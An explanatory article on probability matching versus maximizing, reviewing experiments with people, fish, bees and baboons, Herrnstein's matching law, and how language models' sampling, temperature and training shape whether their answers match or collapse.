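# Do trained AI systems match probabilities or maximize, and why does it matter?

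## What is the difference between matching and maximizing?

Probability matching and maximizing are two ways of choosing among options whose outcomes are uncertain. A chooser that matches picks each option with a frequency equal to its probability of being right or rewarded. A chooser that maximizes always picks the option with the highest expected reward. Psychologists have studied the contrast since the 1950s, mostly in people and animals playing simple guessing games. The same question applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn first from text that people wrote, and then from further training that favours some answers over others. A model could end up copying the spread of human answers, or it could settle on the best answer. Which of these happens affects how far its probabilities can be trusted, how much its answers vary, and how easily an outsider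 can predict its behaviour.

The usual guessing game has two buttons. On every trial one of them gives a reward, the left with probability 0.7 and the right with probability 0.3, regardless of earlier trials. A maximizer presses left every time and wins 70% of trials. A matcher presses left on about 70% of trials and right on the rest. Its choices are independent of where the reward falls, so it wins 58% of trials, 49% when both land on the left (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% when both land on the right (0.3 × 0.3). *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) uses the term over-matching for choosing the better option more often than matching predicts, but not always. For example, someone who presses left 85% of the time wins 64% of trials.

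No mixture can do better than pressing left every time. If q is the share of left presses, the expected share of wins is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. For any task in which the better option wins with probability p, *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017) gives the maximizer's accuracy as p and the matcher's as p² + (1 − p)². The gap between them is (1 − p)(2p − 1). It is zero when the options are equally good or when one of them always wins, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75. The customary 70/30 task has a gap of 12 points, which is close to the maximum.

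A matcher and a maximizer can hold the same correct belief about the odds and still choose differently. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, separates working out a probability from deciding what to do with it. In his example, the evidence makes one hypothesis 72.7% likely. A maximizer names that hypothesis every time, while a matcher names it 72.7% of the time.

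A matcher also doesn't need any belief about the odds. A player could simply repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss. With two buttons, this means pressing whichever button won last time, so the presses split 70/30 just as the payoffs do, although the player never estimates a probability. Feher da Silva and colleagues use this case to argue that the term "probability matching" describes a pattern of behaviour without specifying what produces it. Matching in a model likewise doesn't establish what produces it.

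### Matching to what?

In the button game, a player who matches is matching the frequency of outcomes. A language model could match other things, and these can conflict.

A model can match the frequency of human choices in its training data. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the first stage of training adjusts a model to make the next word in a huge body of text as likely as possible, given the words before it. The model therefore learns to predict what people write, whether or not they are right. Suppose that 70% of the people who answer a quiz question in the training text give the same wrong answer. A model that matches them gives that answer 70% of the time, while a model that maximizes correctness never gives it. A model that always gives the most common human answer is wrong every time, but a tally of its answers looks just as consistent as the maximizer's.

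A model can also match odds that it is told to use. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asks models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, with no opponent and no prize. Here, unlike in the button game, matching is the only correct response, so a model that always chooses the likelier letter fails the task.

The last candidate is the relative size of rewards. If one solution to a problem earns a reward of 3 and another earns 1, a maximizer always gives the first, while a chooser that samples in proportion to reward gives it three-quarters of the time. *FlowRL* (2025) proposes a target of this kind for training language models to reason, to keep training from narrowing them to a few kinds of solution. Its successor, *GFlowRL* (2026), makes the target depend on both the rewards and what the model tended to write before this training.

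A fifth idea, Herrnstein's matching law, has a name confusingly similar to probability matching. It compares an animal's share of responses with its share of rewards earned. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* (Sakai and Fukai, 2008) points out that in the button game, a maximizer satisfies this law but a probability matcher does not.

### Why the same answer every time may not be maximizing

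*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. No number in that range is a better random number than any other, even though a tally of the answers resembles that of a player who has found the better button.

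Collapse is the concentration of a model's answers on one option, whether or not that option is best. A model is maximizing only if the option it concentrates on earns the most reward, so one has to know the rewards before calling it a maximizer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, treats the request for a random number as a test of calibration, arguing that a model with no reason to prefer any option should spread its probability over all of them. A single reply of 42 is acceptable because any number would be, so the fault can be seen only across many requests.

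Sometimes the best policy is to spread choices evenly. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard who can inspect one of four servers at a time, and an attacker who studies the guard's habits and then strikes the server inspected least often. The attacker succeeds with probability 1 minus the smallest inspection share. Inspecting all four servers equally often keeps that probability to 75%. If the guard never inspects one of them, the attacker always succeeds, even if each individual inspection seemed sensible.

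Changing which option a task favours can show whether a model is responding to the task or has a fixed favourite. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to give A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it gave A in every call. When they swapped the odds, its single answer changed to B, so it was responding to the instruction rather than favouring A regardless. It still wasn't maximizing, because neither letter earned a reward and the instruction was to mix them.

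### Where a model's choices come from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text before the model computes the next set. Without adjustment, sampling matches the model's probabilities, so a token with probability 0.7 is drawn 70% of the time. Most of the dispute is about what the model's probabilities themselves match, if anything.

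Temperature (T) is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 a 70/30 split becomes about 84/16, at T = 2 it becomes about 60/40, and at T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token. Lowering the temperature therefore turns matching into over-matching and finally into a constant answer, which is the best answer only if training has made the best answer the most probable one.

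Raising the temperature cannot always correct collapse. On some of the told-odds tasks, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured one answer over the next most likely by more than a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Temperature also acts on each token separately, as Ansari notes, so the formula does not apply to a multi-token answer as a whole.

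Training sets the probabilities, and it comes in stages. The first, pretraining, is the next-token learning on a mass of text, and its product is a base model. A base model continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes it as generally not yet fit for practical use. Everything afterwards is post-training, which for most models draws on these methods:

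- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but applies it to examples of instructions with good responses.
- Preference training uses human comparisons between answers. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.
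- Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a final answer that passes a check, such as a correct solution or a program that passes its tests. Many papers call it RLVR, for "verifiable rewards".

Developers combine these training methods differently. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). Mellum 2's developers skipped RLHF because, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every prompt they trained on. Comparing a base model with the finished product therefore doesn't show which stage caused a difference. To find out, researchers need the versions in between, and Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

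### Measuring a model's choices

The usual measure of how far a model's choices are from a target distribution is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions across all options. If the target is 70/30 and the model answers 100/0, the distance is ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, meaning that 30% of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. It doesn't show the direction of the error, since a model that answered 40/60 would also be 0.3 from the target, so it is best read alongside the actual shares.

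The simplest way to measure those shares is to give the model the same prompt in many fresh conversations and count the replies. This reflects how people use models in practice and works on any model, but it introduces sampling error. Foster puts the margin at about 4.5 percentage points either way with 480 replies to a problem, and nine with 120. Pooling replies from different prompts can also mislead. In one version of Foster's game, the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either move, and Google's Gemma 4 31B chose whichever move the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Because each move was listed first in half the prompts, the pooled share was 50%, as if the model had been choosing at random.

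If developers expose a model's probabilities, researchers can read them directly instead of counting sampled replies. Ansari computes the chance of each number by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then multiplies by the chance that the model stops there, since otherwise every "17" would also count as a "1". For one small model, this method gave the favourite number a probability of 57.9%, compared with 58.7% in a sample of 5,000 replies. The method suits models that answer immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and Gu and colleagues point out that this reasoning may already have determined the number. Probabilities read at that point show near-certainty and don't reflect how much the pick would vary between conversations. Switching the reasoning off avoids this problem, but it measures the model in a different mode.

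A third method has the model choose repeatedly while it can see its earlier choices. This is the closest to the experiments on people, and it can give the opposite result. When Gemma 4 was told to pick a letter with probability one third and allowed to reason, it never picked that letter in fresh conversations. When it made ten choices in a row and could see the earlier ones, it picked the letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Foster calculates that independent draws would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48. The shares now look like matching, but the model is filling a quota, and anyone who can see the record can often predict the next choice.

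Asking for a whole list in one reply raises the same difficulty. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, had 11 models produce 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, once in a single reply and once in separate calls. In single replies, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions. In separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. Each number in a list depends on those before it, which lets a model correct an early imbalance but also lets errors build up as the list grows. Gu and colleagues found lists that repeated every ten numbers, so a list can have nearly the right proportions and still contain very little randomness.

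Scoring human players has the same problem. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a task with ten guesses about cards, seven of every ten marked "1". It labels a person MAX for guessing "1" all ten times, MATCH for guessing it exactly seven times, and OTHER for anything else. But a player who chose "1" with probability 0.7 on each guess would choose it exactly seven times only about 27% of the time. Most such players would be labeled OTHER, and the MATCH label would mainly go to people who deliberately guess "1" seven times. Saldana and colleagues use the last 60 trials of a longer game and allow for chance, counting anyone who picks the better option between 57% and 81% of the time as a matcher. This range still overlaps with the 37% to 63% range for a player who presses two buttons at random.

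## Do people match or maximize?

In a typical guessing game, some people maximize, others roughly match, and many fall in between. The mix depends on how long the game is and how the experimenter presents it.

### From light bulbs to cash prizes

By 1939 psychologists were asking people to guess which of two light bulbs would come on next. One bulb lit more often, and they had to learn this from experience. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) traces the discovery of probability matching to Grant, Hake and Hornseth (1951) and Goodnow (1955). William Estes also proposed a learning equation in the 1950s that predicts matching under some conditions.

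Economists later saw probability matching cited as evidence that people do not maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcomes to the person choosing. In *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, Vulkan (2000) surveyed the experiments on repeated choices between two options and noted conflicting views about what the term meant and whether the data were valid. One reason for doubt is that some researchers have found matching to be rare when people are paid for correct guesses, according to Vecon Lab's *Probability Matching Experiment*, a University of Virginia page for running the game in class.

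In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (2002), Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy used large payments and long training to help players find the best strategy. After every 50 trials, they also told each player how often their choices had been right and how often an optimal strategy would have been right. They counted anyone who chose the better option 50 times in a row as a maximizer.

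Later experimenters varied the pay and the feedback. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, Koehler and James (2009) paid students well but never told them whether a guess was right. In *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, Schulze, James and colleagues (2019) paid a cent per correct guess and showed every outcome. Feher da Silva and colleagues did the same in a shorter game.

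| Study | Trials and odds | Reward for a correct guess | Feedback | Choices of the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanks and colleagues, shorter experiment | 300 | Cash | Own score and best possible score every 50 trials | 6 of 16 players chose it 50 times in a row |
| Shanks and colleagues, longer experiment | 1,800 | Cash | Same | 8 of 12 players chose it 50 times in a row |
| Koehler and James, 2009 | 20 at 75/25 | 50 cents | None | 14 of 102 students always chose it; 46 matched exactly |
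| Feher da Silva and colleagues | 300 at 70/30 | A point toward course credit, or 5 cents | After every guess | 77% of choices in the last 100 trials |
| Schulze and colleagues, 2019 | 500 at 75/25 | 1 cent | After every guess, plus a score every 100 trials | 57 of 162 players chose it on at least 95% of the last 100 trials |

Shanks and colleagues took their results as support for rational choice theory, because many players maximized and because pay, feedback and training all helped. In their 2014 review, Koehler and James were more struck by how long players took to maximize, despite repeated hints that a better strategy existed. The 50-trial streak criterion also makes the two experiments hard to compare. Someone who chose the better option on a random 90% of trials would have about a 13% chance of such a streak in the shorter experiment and about a 60% chance in the longer one. Part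 of the rise from 6 in 16 to 8 in 12 may therefore come from players having more chances to qualify in the longer experiment.

### What the average hides

A group's average can be close to the odds even if no individual matches. If 40 of 100 players always press left and the other 60 toss a coin each time, the group presses left on 70% of trials.

The spread between players helps tell these cases apart. In the 300-trial game of Feher da Silva and colleagues, the standard deviation between players was 10 percentage points over the last 100 trials. If all 84 players had had the same tendency, luck would have produced a spread of only about 4 points, so the players did differ. But a mix of maximizers and coin-tossers with the same average would have produced a spread of about 25 points. Most of these players evidently leaned toward the better option without committing to it.

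The 2019 experiment by Schulze and colleagues had a clearer group of maximizers, about a third of the players by the end. Fourteen of the 162 met the 95% standard in the first hundred trials, and some players never chose the worse option. The researchers suspected that these players already knew the task, because a newcomer should need some time to learn which option is better.

Whether people mix seems to depend on the person as well as the game. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people make the same choice twenty times at once, in games against others and in individual decisions. A sizable fraction mixed their answers in every setting, even where one option was clearly better.

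### Searching for patterns

A player who suspects a hidden rule will try to predict every outcome, including the rare ones. A correct rule for a 70/30 sequence would predict the rarer outcome 30% of the time, so a player who tries plausible rules will match probabilities.

People do look for such rules. Schulze, Gaissmaier and Newell (*Maximizing as satisficing*, 2020) recorded 27 groups of three playing a guessing game together. Twenty-five groups talked about a possible pattern, and all 27 analysed the sequence for one.

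Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, asked whether matching helps people when there is a pattern to find. Their players faced a random sequence and then a repeating one. Those who matched during the random sequence were more likely than the maximizers to discover the pattern in the repeating one. On this view, matchers are looking for patterns, a sensible strategy that cannot work when the sequence is random. Gaissmaier and Schooler did not think this was true of every matcher, though. Some seemed simply to repeat a choice after a win and switch after a loss, and in one of the two experiments these players had low working memory capacity, meaning they could hold less information in mind.

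The 2020 study by Schulze and colleagues used a similar design, with 81 people playing alone as well as the 27 groups. Each played 288 random trials with a 67/33 split and 288 trials of a repeating 12-outcome sequence, earning 2 cents per correct guess. This time matchers were not significantly better at finding the pattern. The successful players had mostly chosen the more common outcome on 70% to 90% of the random trials, but players' choices on those trials explained only about 9% of the differences in accuracy on the sequence.

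Seven groups kept maximizing during the patterned half, choosing the more common outcome and being right about 67% of the time, when they could have been right every time by following the pattern. In discussion, some groups had reasoned that a pattern might exist but would be too hard to work out. Someone who always picks the same option may have understood that the sequence is random, or may have given up looking for a pattern.

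Koehler and James showed in 2009 that people can match without searching for patterns. They told students about 40 marbles drawn from a bag, 30 of one colour and 10 of another. Half the students saw the marbles one by one, and half saw only the totals. For the next 20 draws, half guessed one marble at a time, while the others stated how many times they would guess the more common colour. Students who saw only the totals could not spot a pattern, and those who gave only a total could not use one. Yet matching was about equally common in all conditions.

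Each student's score was based on their own estimate of the odds, with 0 for matching and 1 for maximizing. The average was 0.12. For a student who put the chance of green at 70%, that means guessing green about 74% of the time. In a second experiment, with 123 students and imaginary payments, 46 matched exactly and 11 maximized. More than half of the exact matchers had seen only totals and answered only with totals, the condition in which patterns could matter least.

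The reasoning behind the pattern account also has a gap, because a player could keep choosing the better option while watching for a pattern, and this would leave more attention for the search. In their 2014 review, Koehler and James say that the best causal evidence for the account comes from experiments that change how random a sequence looks. Wolford and colleagues (2004) made the outcomes alternate more often, which looks more random to most people although it is less so, and players then maximized more. But Koehler and James also raised the possibility, which still needed testing, that the decision to match comes first and leads to the search for patterns. Players who have already decided to guess green 70% of the time still need to decide when, so they look for an order. When none appears, they may reconsider the whole plan.

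### An intuition that deliberation can override

Koehler and James think that matching is the first strategy that comes to mind. When people hear that green has a 70% chance, they readily expect seven greens in ten draws, and then they guess green seven times. They answer an easy question about what will happen instead of a harder one about how to bet.

If this is right, many matchers should recognize the better strategy when it is described to them. After the 2009 game, Koehler and James described several strategies and had students rank them by expected winnings. Of the 46 exact matchers, 18 ranked maximizing above matching, while only one of the 14 maximizers ranked matching higher. Still, 52 of the 102 students ranked matching above maximizing, so about half did not recognize the better strategy even when they compared the two directly.

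In a later experiment, described in their 2014 review, the same two researchers asked some students to judge which strategy would earn more before they played the game. In each of ten pairs of cups, a dollar coin was under either the red cup or the green one, depending on the roll of a die with seven green faces and three red ones. Students who compared the strategies first were more likely to maximize than students who started playing right away.

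In another of their experiments, some students predicted the outcome of one 70/30 game ten times, while others predicted the outcomes of ten different games, such as a wheel of fortune or a draw of ping-pong balls, each with the same 70/30 odds. Both groups had the same information about strategies. With the repeated game, 38% of students matched exactly and 44% maximized, compared with 3% and 70% with ten different games. This is good evidence for the intuition account, because ten unrelated games make it less natural to expect "seven of one and three of the other" but leave the best strategy unchanged.

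People also follow the frequencies when they are only saying what they expect. Umbach, Schwager and colleagues (2012), in *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?*, showed people three kinds of picture over 600 trials, in proportions of 60%, 30% and 10%. On each trial, people named the picture they expected, then pressed a key for the one that appeared. Their predictions soon followed the proportions. Partway through, the experimenters began punishing slow reactions to the 30% picture with an unpleasant noise. Reactions to it sped up at once, but the spoken predictions kept following the original frequencies. So people's guesses can reflect what they expect to see more than what would be most useful to prepare for.

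Encouraging people to think harder seems to reduce matching. Rubinstein (2002) asked two classes to imagine winning a prize for each correct guess about five hidden cards. Green was the most common of the four colours in the deck, so the best answer was green every time. Only 42% of one class and 38% of the other gave that answer, even though nobody had to learn the odds. About 30% of students matched, guessing green twice and each other colour once. Kogler and Kühberger (2007) used the same task and found that 15% of people maximized when it looked like a lottery. When they presented it as a test of statistical competence and advised people to reconsider their first answer, 43% maximized.

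Knowing some statistics is apparently not enough to make people maximize. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) found in *To maximize or randomize* that people who had taken probability and statistics classes mixed their choices more than those who hadn't, as did people who thought they had found a pattern. A willingness to question one's first answer may matter more than training. In the cup experiment, students who did better on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers chose the likelier cup more often (a correlation of 0.40), and the link remained after accounting for mathematical ability.

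### Limited cognitive resources

The two explanations predict opposite effects of distraction. If players match because they are searching hard for patterns, distracting them with another task should make them match less. If they match because of a quick intuition that careful thought can correct, distracting them should make them match more.

Wolford and colleagues (2004) reported that players who had to remember the last three digits on the screen maximized more than players with no second task. This became important evidence for pattern search, but each condition had only ten people.

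Schulze and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with 162 people and a plan published in advance. Some players remembered digits while guessing, some compared shapes, and some only guessed. The groups did not differ in how often they chose the better option in the last 100 trials. In the main comparison, between the digit group and those who only guessed, the data were about four times as likely if remembering digits had no effect as if it had one. This result removes much of the support that distraction experiments gave to the pattern-search account. It doesn't favour the intuition account either, since matching did not rise.

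Two effects could be cancelling out. In their earlier review, Koehler and James suggested that matching is easy to think of but tiring to carry out, because the player has to keep track of the proportions. Maximizing is harder to think of but easier to carry out, since the player can press one button repeatedly while thinking about something else.

### Exploration and recency

These explanations are more about the strategy a player adopts than about how hundreds of wins and losses shape later choices. Feher da Silva and colleagues used a learning model to estimate how much several habits hurt the performance of the 84 players in their 300-trial game.

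The model keeps a running score for each button. To allow for pattern search, it keeps separate scores for each recent history of k outcomes. With k = 1, for example, it has one pair of scores for trials that follow a left outcome and another for trials that follow a right. After every trial it shrinks the old scores and adds 1 to the button that turned out to be correct, whether or not the player pressed it. The probability of choosing button 1 is then

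p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(E₁ − E₀))),

where E₁ and E₀ are the current scores. The number θ sets how firmly the player follows them. At θ = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as θ grows the player almost always takes the button with the higher score. A low θ therefore means more exploration. Two other numbers control the shrinking. Forgetting (A) reduces every score on every trial, while recency (ρ) further reduces only the scores for the history that has just occurred, so that new experience counts for more.

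The median fitted values were θ = 0.23, A = 0.99 and ρ = 0.96. Together, A and ρ mean that the scores of a player who does not search for patterns keep about 95% of their value from one trial to the next, so an outcome has only 8% of its original weight after 50 trials. At 70/30 odds, the better button's average lead then settles at about 0.4/0.05, or 8 points. With θ = 0.23, a lead of 8 gives a 0.86 probability of choosing the better button, so a player who has learned which button is better still presses the other about one time in seven.

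By the model's estimate, 85% of players searched for patterns, almost all of them using only the last one or two outcomes. This search reduced their accuracy only a little. The fitted model chose the better button on 76% of the last 100 trials, close to the players' 77%. Simulated players without pattern search reached 82%, those without recency 89%, and those without exploration 94%. Exploration could only lower accuracy in this game, because players saw where the reward was whichever button they pressed.

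The model never estimates a probability, but its choices come close to matching at other odds too. After 1,000 simulated trials, it chose the better option 65% of the time when that option won 60%, and 90% of the time when it won 90%.

The fit also conflicts with the simpler explanation that some matchers repeat a guess after a win and switch after a loss. Gaissmaier and Schooler had classified more than 30% of players in one experiment, and more than half in the other, as using this strategy. Feher da Silva and colleagues estimated that no more than 15% of their own players used it. About 65% of their players' guesses did repeat the previous outcome, but the pattern-search model produced nearly the same figure and better predicted people whose data it had not seen.

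The ranking of causes is less certain than it looks from the figures. The researchers inferred people's tendencies to explore and to favour recent events from one set of choices, then removed those tendencies in simulation without changing them in actual players. "Exploration" in this model also covers any behaviour the other parts don't explain, so it could include a player acting on a sudden hunch about a pattern.

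### Matching in perception

Something like matching also appears when people judge where a sound came from. In *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010) had 146 observers complete 525 trials of brief sounds and flashes, presented alone or together, from five positions. When a sound and a flash came together, observers reported a position for each. The flash was a useful clue to the sound's position if both had the same source, but misleading otherwise.

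Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the sound and the flash came from separate sources. An observer could blend two estimates of the sound's location, giving 70% of the weight to the one that ignores the flash and 30% to the one that combines the sound with the flash. A maximizer would always use the estimate that ignores the flash, because separate sources are more likely. A matcher would use it on 70% of such trials and the combined estimate on the other 30%. Wozny and colleagues fitted all three strategies to each of 146 observers. Among the 110 whose results clearly favoured one strategy, 82 were matchers, 18 blended, and 10 maximized. Matchers made up 64% of the full group.

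These observers weren't guessing a sequence of coloured lights, so a habit of expecting seven greens in ten is very unlikely to explain their matching. But the evidence is less direct than in a guessing game, because the experimenters didn't set the 70% that the observer supposedly matched. That figure comes from a fitted model of how the observer interprets sights and sounds, so the result depends on the model being right. People might instead always choose the more probable explanation, except that they need more than 50% confidence before choosing one of them. When the researchers allowed for this kind of bias, matching was still the best fit for 72% of the 110 observers.

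### What a model trained on these choices would learn

A model trained to predict these players would learn a mixture of their strategies. Suppose a third of players always press the better button and the rest choose at random, pressing it 70% of the time. Without information about the player, the best prediction gives the better button a probability of 0.8, which looks like over-matching even though no player presses it 80% of the time.

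The model's prediction changes when it is given a player's earlier choices. After ten presses of the better button in a row, the chance that the player is a maximizer is about 95%, and the probability that the next press is also the better button rises to 98%. A single press of the other button rules out a maximizer and lowers that probability to 70%. The same model could therefore appear to match or to maximize, depending on which earlier choices it is given.

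It would also matter whether the model learned from people's choices or from what they said about those choices. The 18 students who matched and then ranked maximizing higher would teach it to match through their choices but to maximize through their rankings.

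## Do animals match, and when does matching pay?

In guessing games for food, rats, monkeys and baboons usually maximize, fish and pigeons sometimes match, and honeybees fall somewhere in between. A fish may switch from matching to maximizing when the experimenter changes what happens after a wrong choice.

### Fish, pigeons and rats

In *Probability-Matching in the Fish* (1961), Behrend and Bitterman lowered a black target and a white one into the tanks of African mouthbreeders. A fish that struck the correct target earned a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the experimenters removed both targets and brought back only the correct one, so the fish could still earn its pellet. Psychologists call this guidance or correction. When one target was correct on 70% of trials, the fish chose it first 68% of the time on average. Individual fish averaged between 59% and 76%, so the group average did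 not come from combining fish that always chose the better target with fish that chose each target half the time. When a target was correct on 20% of trials, the fish chose it 19% of the time.

The matching disappeared when Behrend and Bitterman dropped the correction step. A wrong choice then ended the trial without food, and the fish in the 70/30 task came to choose the better target about as consistently as fish for which that target was always correct. When correction ensures that every trial ends with a pellet, a matcher loses only a little time, but without correction it earns less food than a maximizer. The experimenters made up the missing food at the end of each day, so the fish were probably responding to the immediate result of each choice rather than to going hungry.

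In another of their experiments, the fish matched each target's share of all their food, oddly including food from trials where they had no choice. On half of the day's 20 trials, the fish chose between two targets that were correct equally often. On the other half, the experimenters presented only one target. It was the same target nine times out of ten, so that target supplied 70% of the day's food. When the fish had a choice, they picked it 68% of the time.

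Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, reported similar matching in goldfish, painted turtles and pigeons when the procedure let them correct a wrong choice. Rats and rhesus monkeys tended to maximize. When a mammal's choices matched the odds, Bitterman could find a system behind them, such as repeating whichever choice had just been rewarded. In the fish, turtles and pigeons, each choice seemed to be independent of earlier trials. He thought this difference might reflect a real evolutionary divergence in how animals learn. But he also warned that small changes in training could make matching appear or disappear, and that nobody knew how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry.

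Later work with rats fits his description. In *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* (Lavan, McDonald and colleagues, 2011), four rats chose, without correction, between two drinking spouts that gave sugar water with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Within five sessions, all four were choosing the better spout more than 95% of the time.

### Honeybees

Fischer, Couvillon and Bitterman (1993), in *Choice in honeybees as a function of the probability of reward*, trained 84 bees to choose between scented dishes, one holding sugar solution and the other water. In their theory, a scent becomes more attractive after a reward and less attractive after a disappointment. If r is the more attractive scent's share of the total attractiveness, the probability of choosing it is

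P = 0.5 + 0.625(2r − 1)^0.75.

Under a matching rule, P would equal r, while under a maximizing rule, P would be 1 whenever r is above one half. At r = 0.7, the bees' rule gives about 0.81, which is over-matching. The researchers had fitted the rule to earlier experiments, and it predicted the new results with substantial accuracy. But r depends on what the bee has learned so far as well as on the odds, so the 0.81 figure doesn't predict choices in a 70/30 task.

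*Honey bees solve a multi-comparison ranking task by probability matching* (MaBouDi, Marshall and Barron, 2020) tested 20 bees on a harder problem with five ranked colours. Each training trial offered two of the colours, with sugar on the higher-ranked one and bitter quinine on the other. The top colour was therefore sweet in all eight of its trials, the second in four of six, the fourth in two of six, and the last in none. In later tests with plain water, the bees preferred the top colour to the last more strongly than they preferred the second to the fourth. Bees that always chose the higher-ranked colour would have shown an equally strong preference in both tests.

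MaBouDi and colleagues concluded that the bees were matching, which requires a record for each colour but no comparison between colours. The bees' graded preferences count against strict maximizing, but over-matching would produce them too. The training also differed from a guessing game, because the same colour was always rewarded within any given pair.

### Baboons and people on the same task

Differences between species are hard to interpret when each species does a different task, so Saldana and colleagues gave 238 people and 20 Guinea baboons nearly identical ones. Participants chose between coloured shapes on a screen. People played for one or two cents, and baboons for a pellet of dry wheat. In the main conditions, one shape was correct on 70% of trials, and the remaining 30% went to one other shape or was split between two.

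People counted as maximizers if they chose the better shape on at least 94% of their last 60 trials. For baboons, the researchers used the last 240 trials. The table shows the uncorrected results.

| Players | Shapes | Trials | Maximized | Over-matched | Matched or chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 2 | 240 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 people | 3 | 240 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 39 people | 2 | 480 | 13 | 8 | 18 |
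| 39 people | 3 | 480 | 26 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 baboons | 2 | 2,400 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 baboons | 3 | 2,400 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The baboons played for much longer than the people, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. The baboons had switched from exploring to maximizing by their second block of 240 trials, while many people were still mixing their choices after 480 trials.

Saldana and colleagues favour the explanation that people match because they are looking for a pattern. They argue that a third shape makes a pattern harder to find and remember, so people stop looking sooner and maximize. This fits the table, although the experiment did not measure whether anyone was looking for a pattern. The claim that people do not match by default has firmer support, because even in the longer two-shape game, only 11 of the 39 people fell clearly into the matching group.

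Adding correction had no detectable effect on the people, but only 2 of the 13 baboons that played this version maximized. Most of the others kept touching the same part of the screen while the shapes changed places, so they chose the better shape only about half the time. With two shapes, this takes an average of 1.5 touches per pellet, only slightly more than the 1.3 a maximizer needs because 30% of trials require a second touch. Saldana and colleagues infer that finding the better shape on every trial takes some effort, which the baboons avoided when it earned them no extra food. Correction weakened maximizing in both fish and baboons, but only the fish matched.

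### The matching law

The matching law also comes from work with pigeons. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two buttons that delivered food at different rates. The pigeons divided their pecks in the same proportion as the food they obtained. The law expresses this as

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses to the two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards earned from them. Unlike the odds in a guessing game, these rewards depend on the animal's own choices.

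In the 70/30 button game, a maximizer who presses left 100 times earns about 70 rewards. The left button has 100% of the responses and 100% of the rewards, so the maximizer satisfies the law. A probability matcher earns about 49 rewards from 70 presses on the left and 9 from 30 presses on the right. The left button has 70% of the responses but 49/58, or 84%, of the rewards, so the matcher violates the law.

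Someone who always presses the right button also satisfies the matching law, because 100% of their responses and 100% of their rewards are on the right, but they earn only about 30 rewards. Satisfying the law therefore doesn't show that an animal is choosing well. Real animals often deviate from it. A generalized version, which *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* attributes to Baum, allows for side preferences and for a weaker response to differences in reward. In a typical fit, an animal that gets four times as much food from one option responds to it only about three times as often.

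### When spreading choices pays

Herrnstein's pigeons had a good reason to use both buttons. Food became available at unpredictable times and stayed available until the bird pecked for it, so the longer a bird left a button alone, the more likely a peck there was to produce food. Lavan and colleagues note that the best policy in such a setting is close to matching.

Suppose a bird visits one of two feeders at a time. Before each visit, the left feeder refills with probability 0.3 if it is empty, and the right one with probability 0.1. Food stays until the bird takes it. A bird that always goes left finds food on 30% of visits. If it makes every fifth visit to the right, it finds food there 41% of the time, because the feeder has had five chances to refill. Its first visit back to the left succeeds 51% of the time, and the next three succeed 30% of the time. Overall, it finds food on 36% of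 visits. If it instead chose at random, going left 80% of the time, it would still find food on 35% of visits. About 80% of its food would then come from the left, as the matching law requires.

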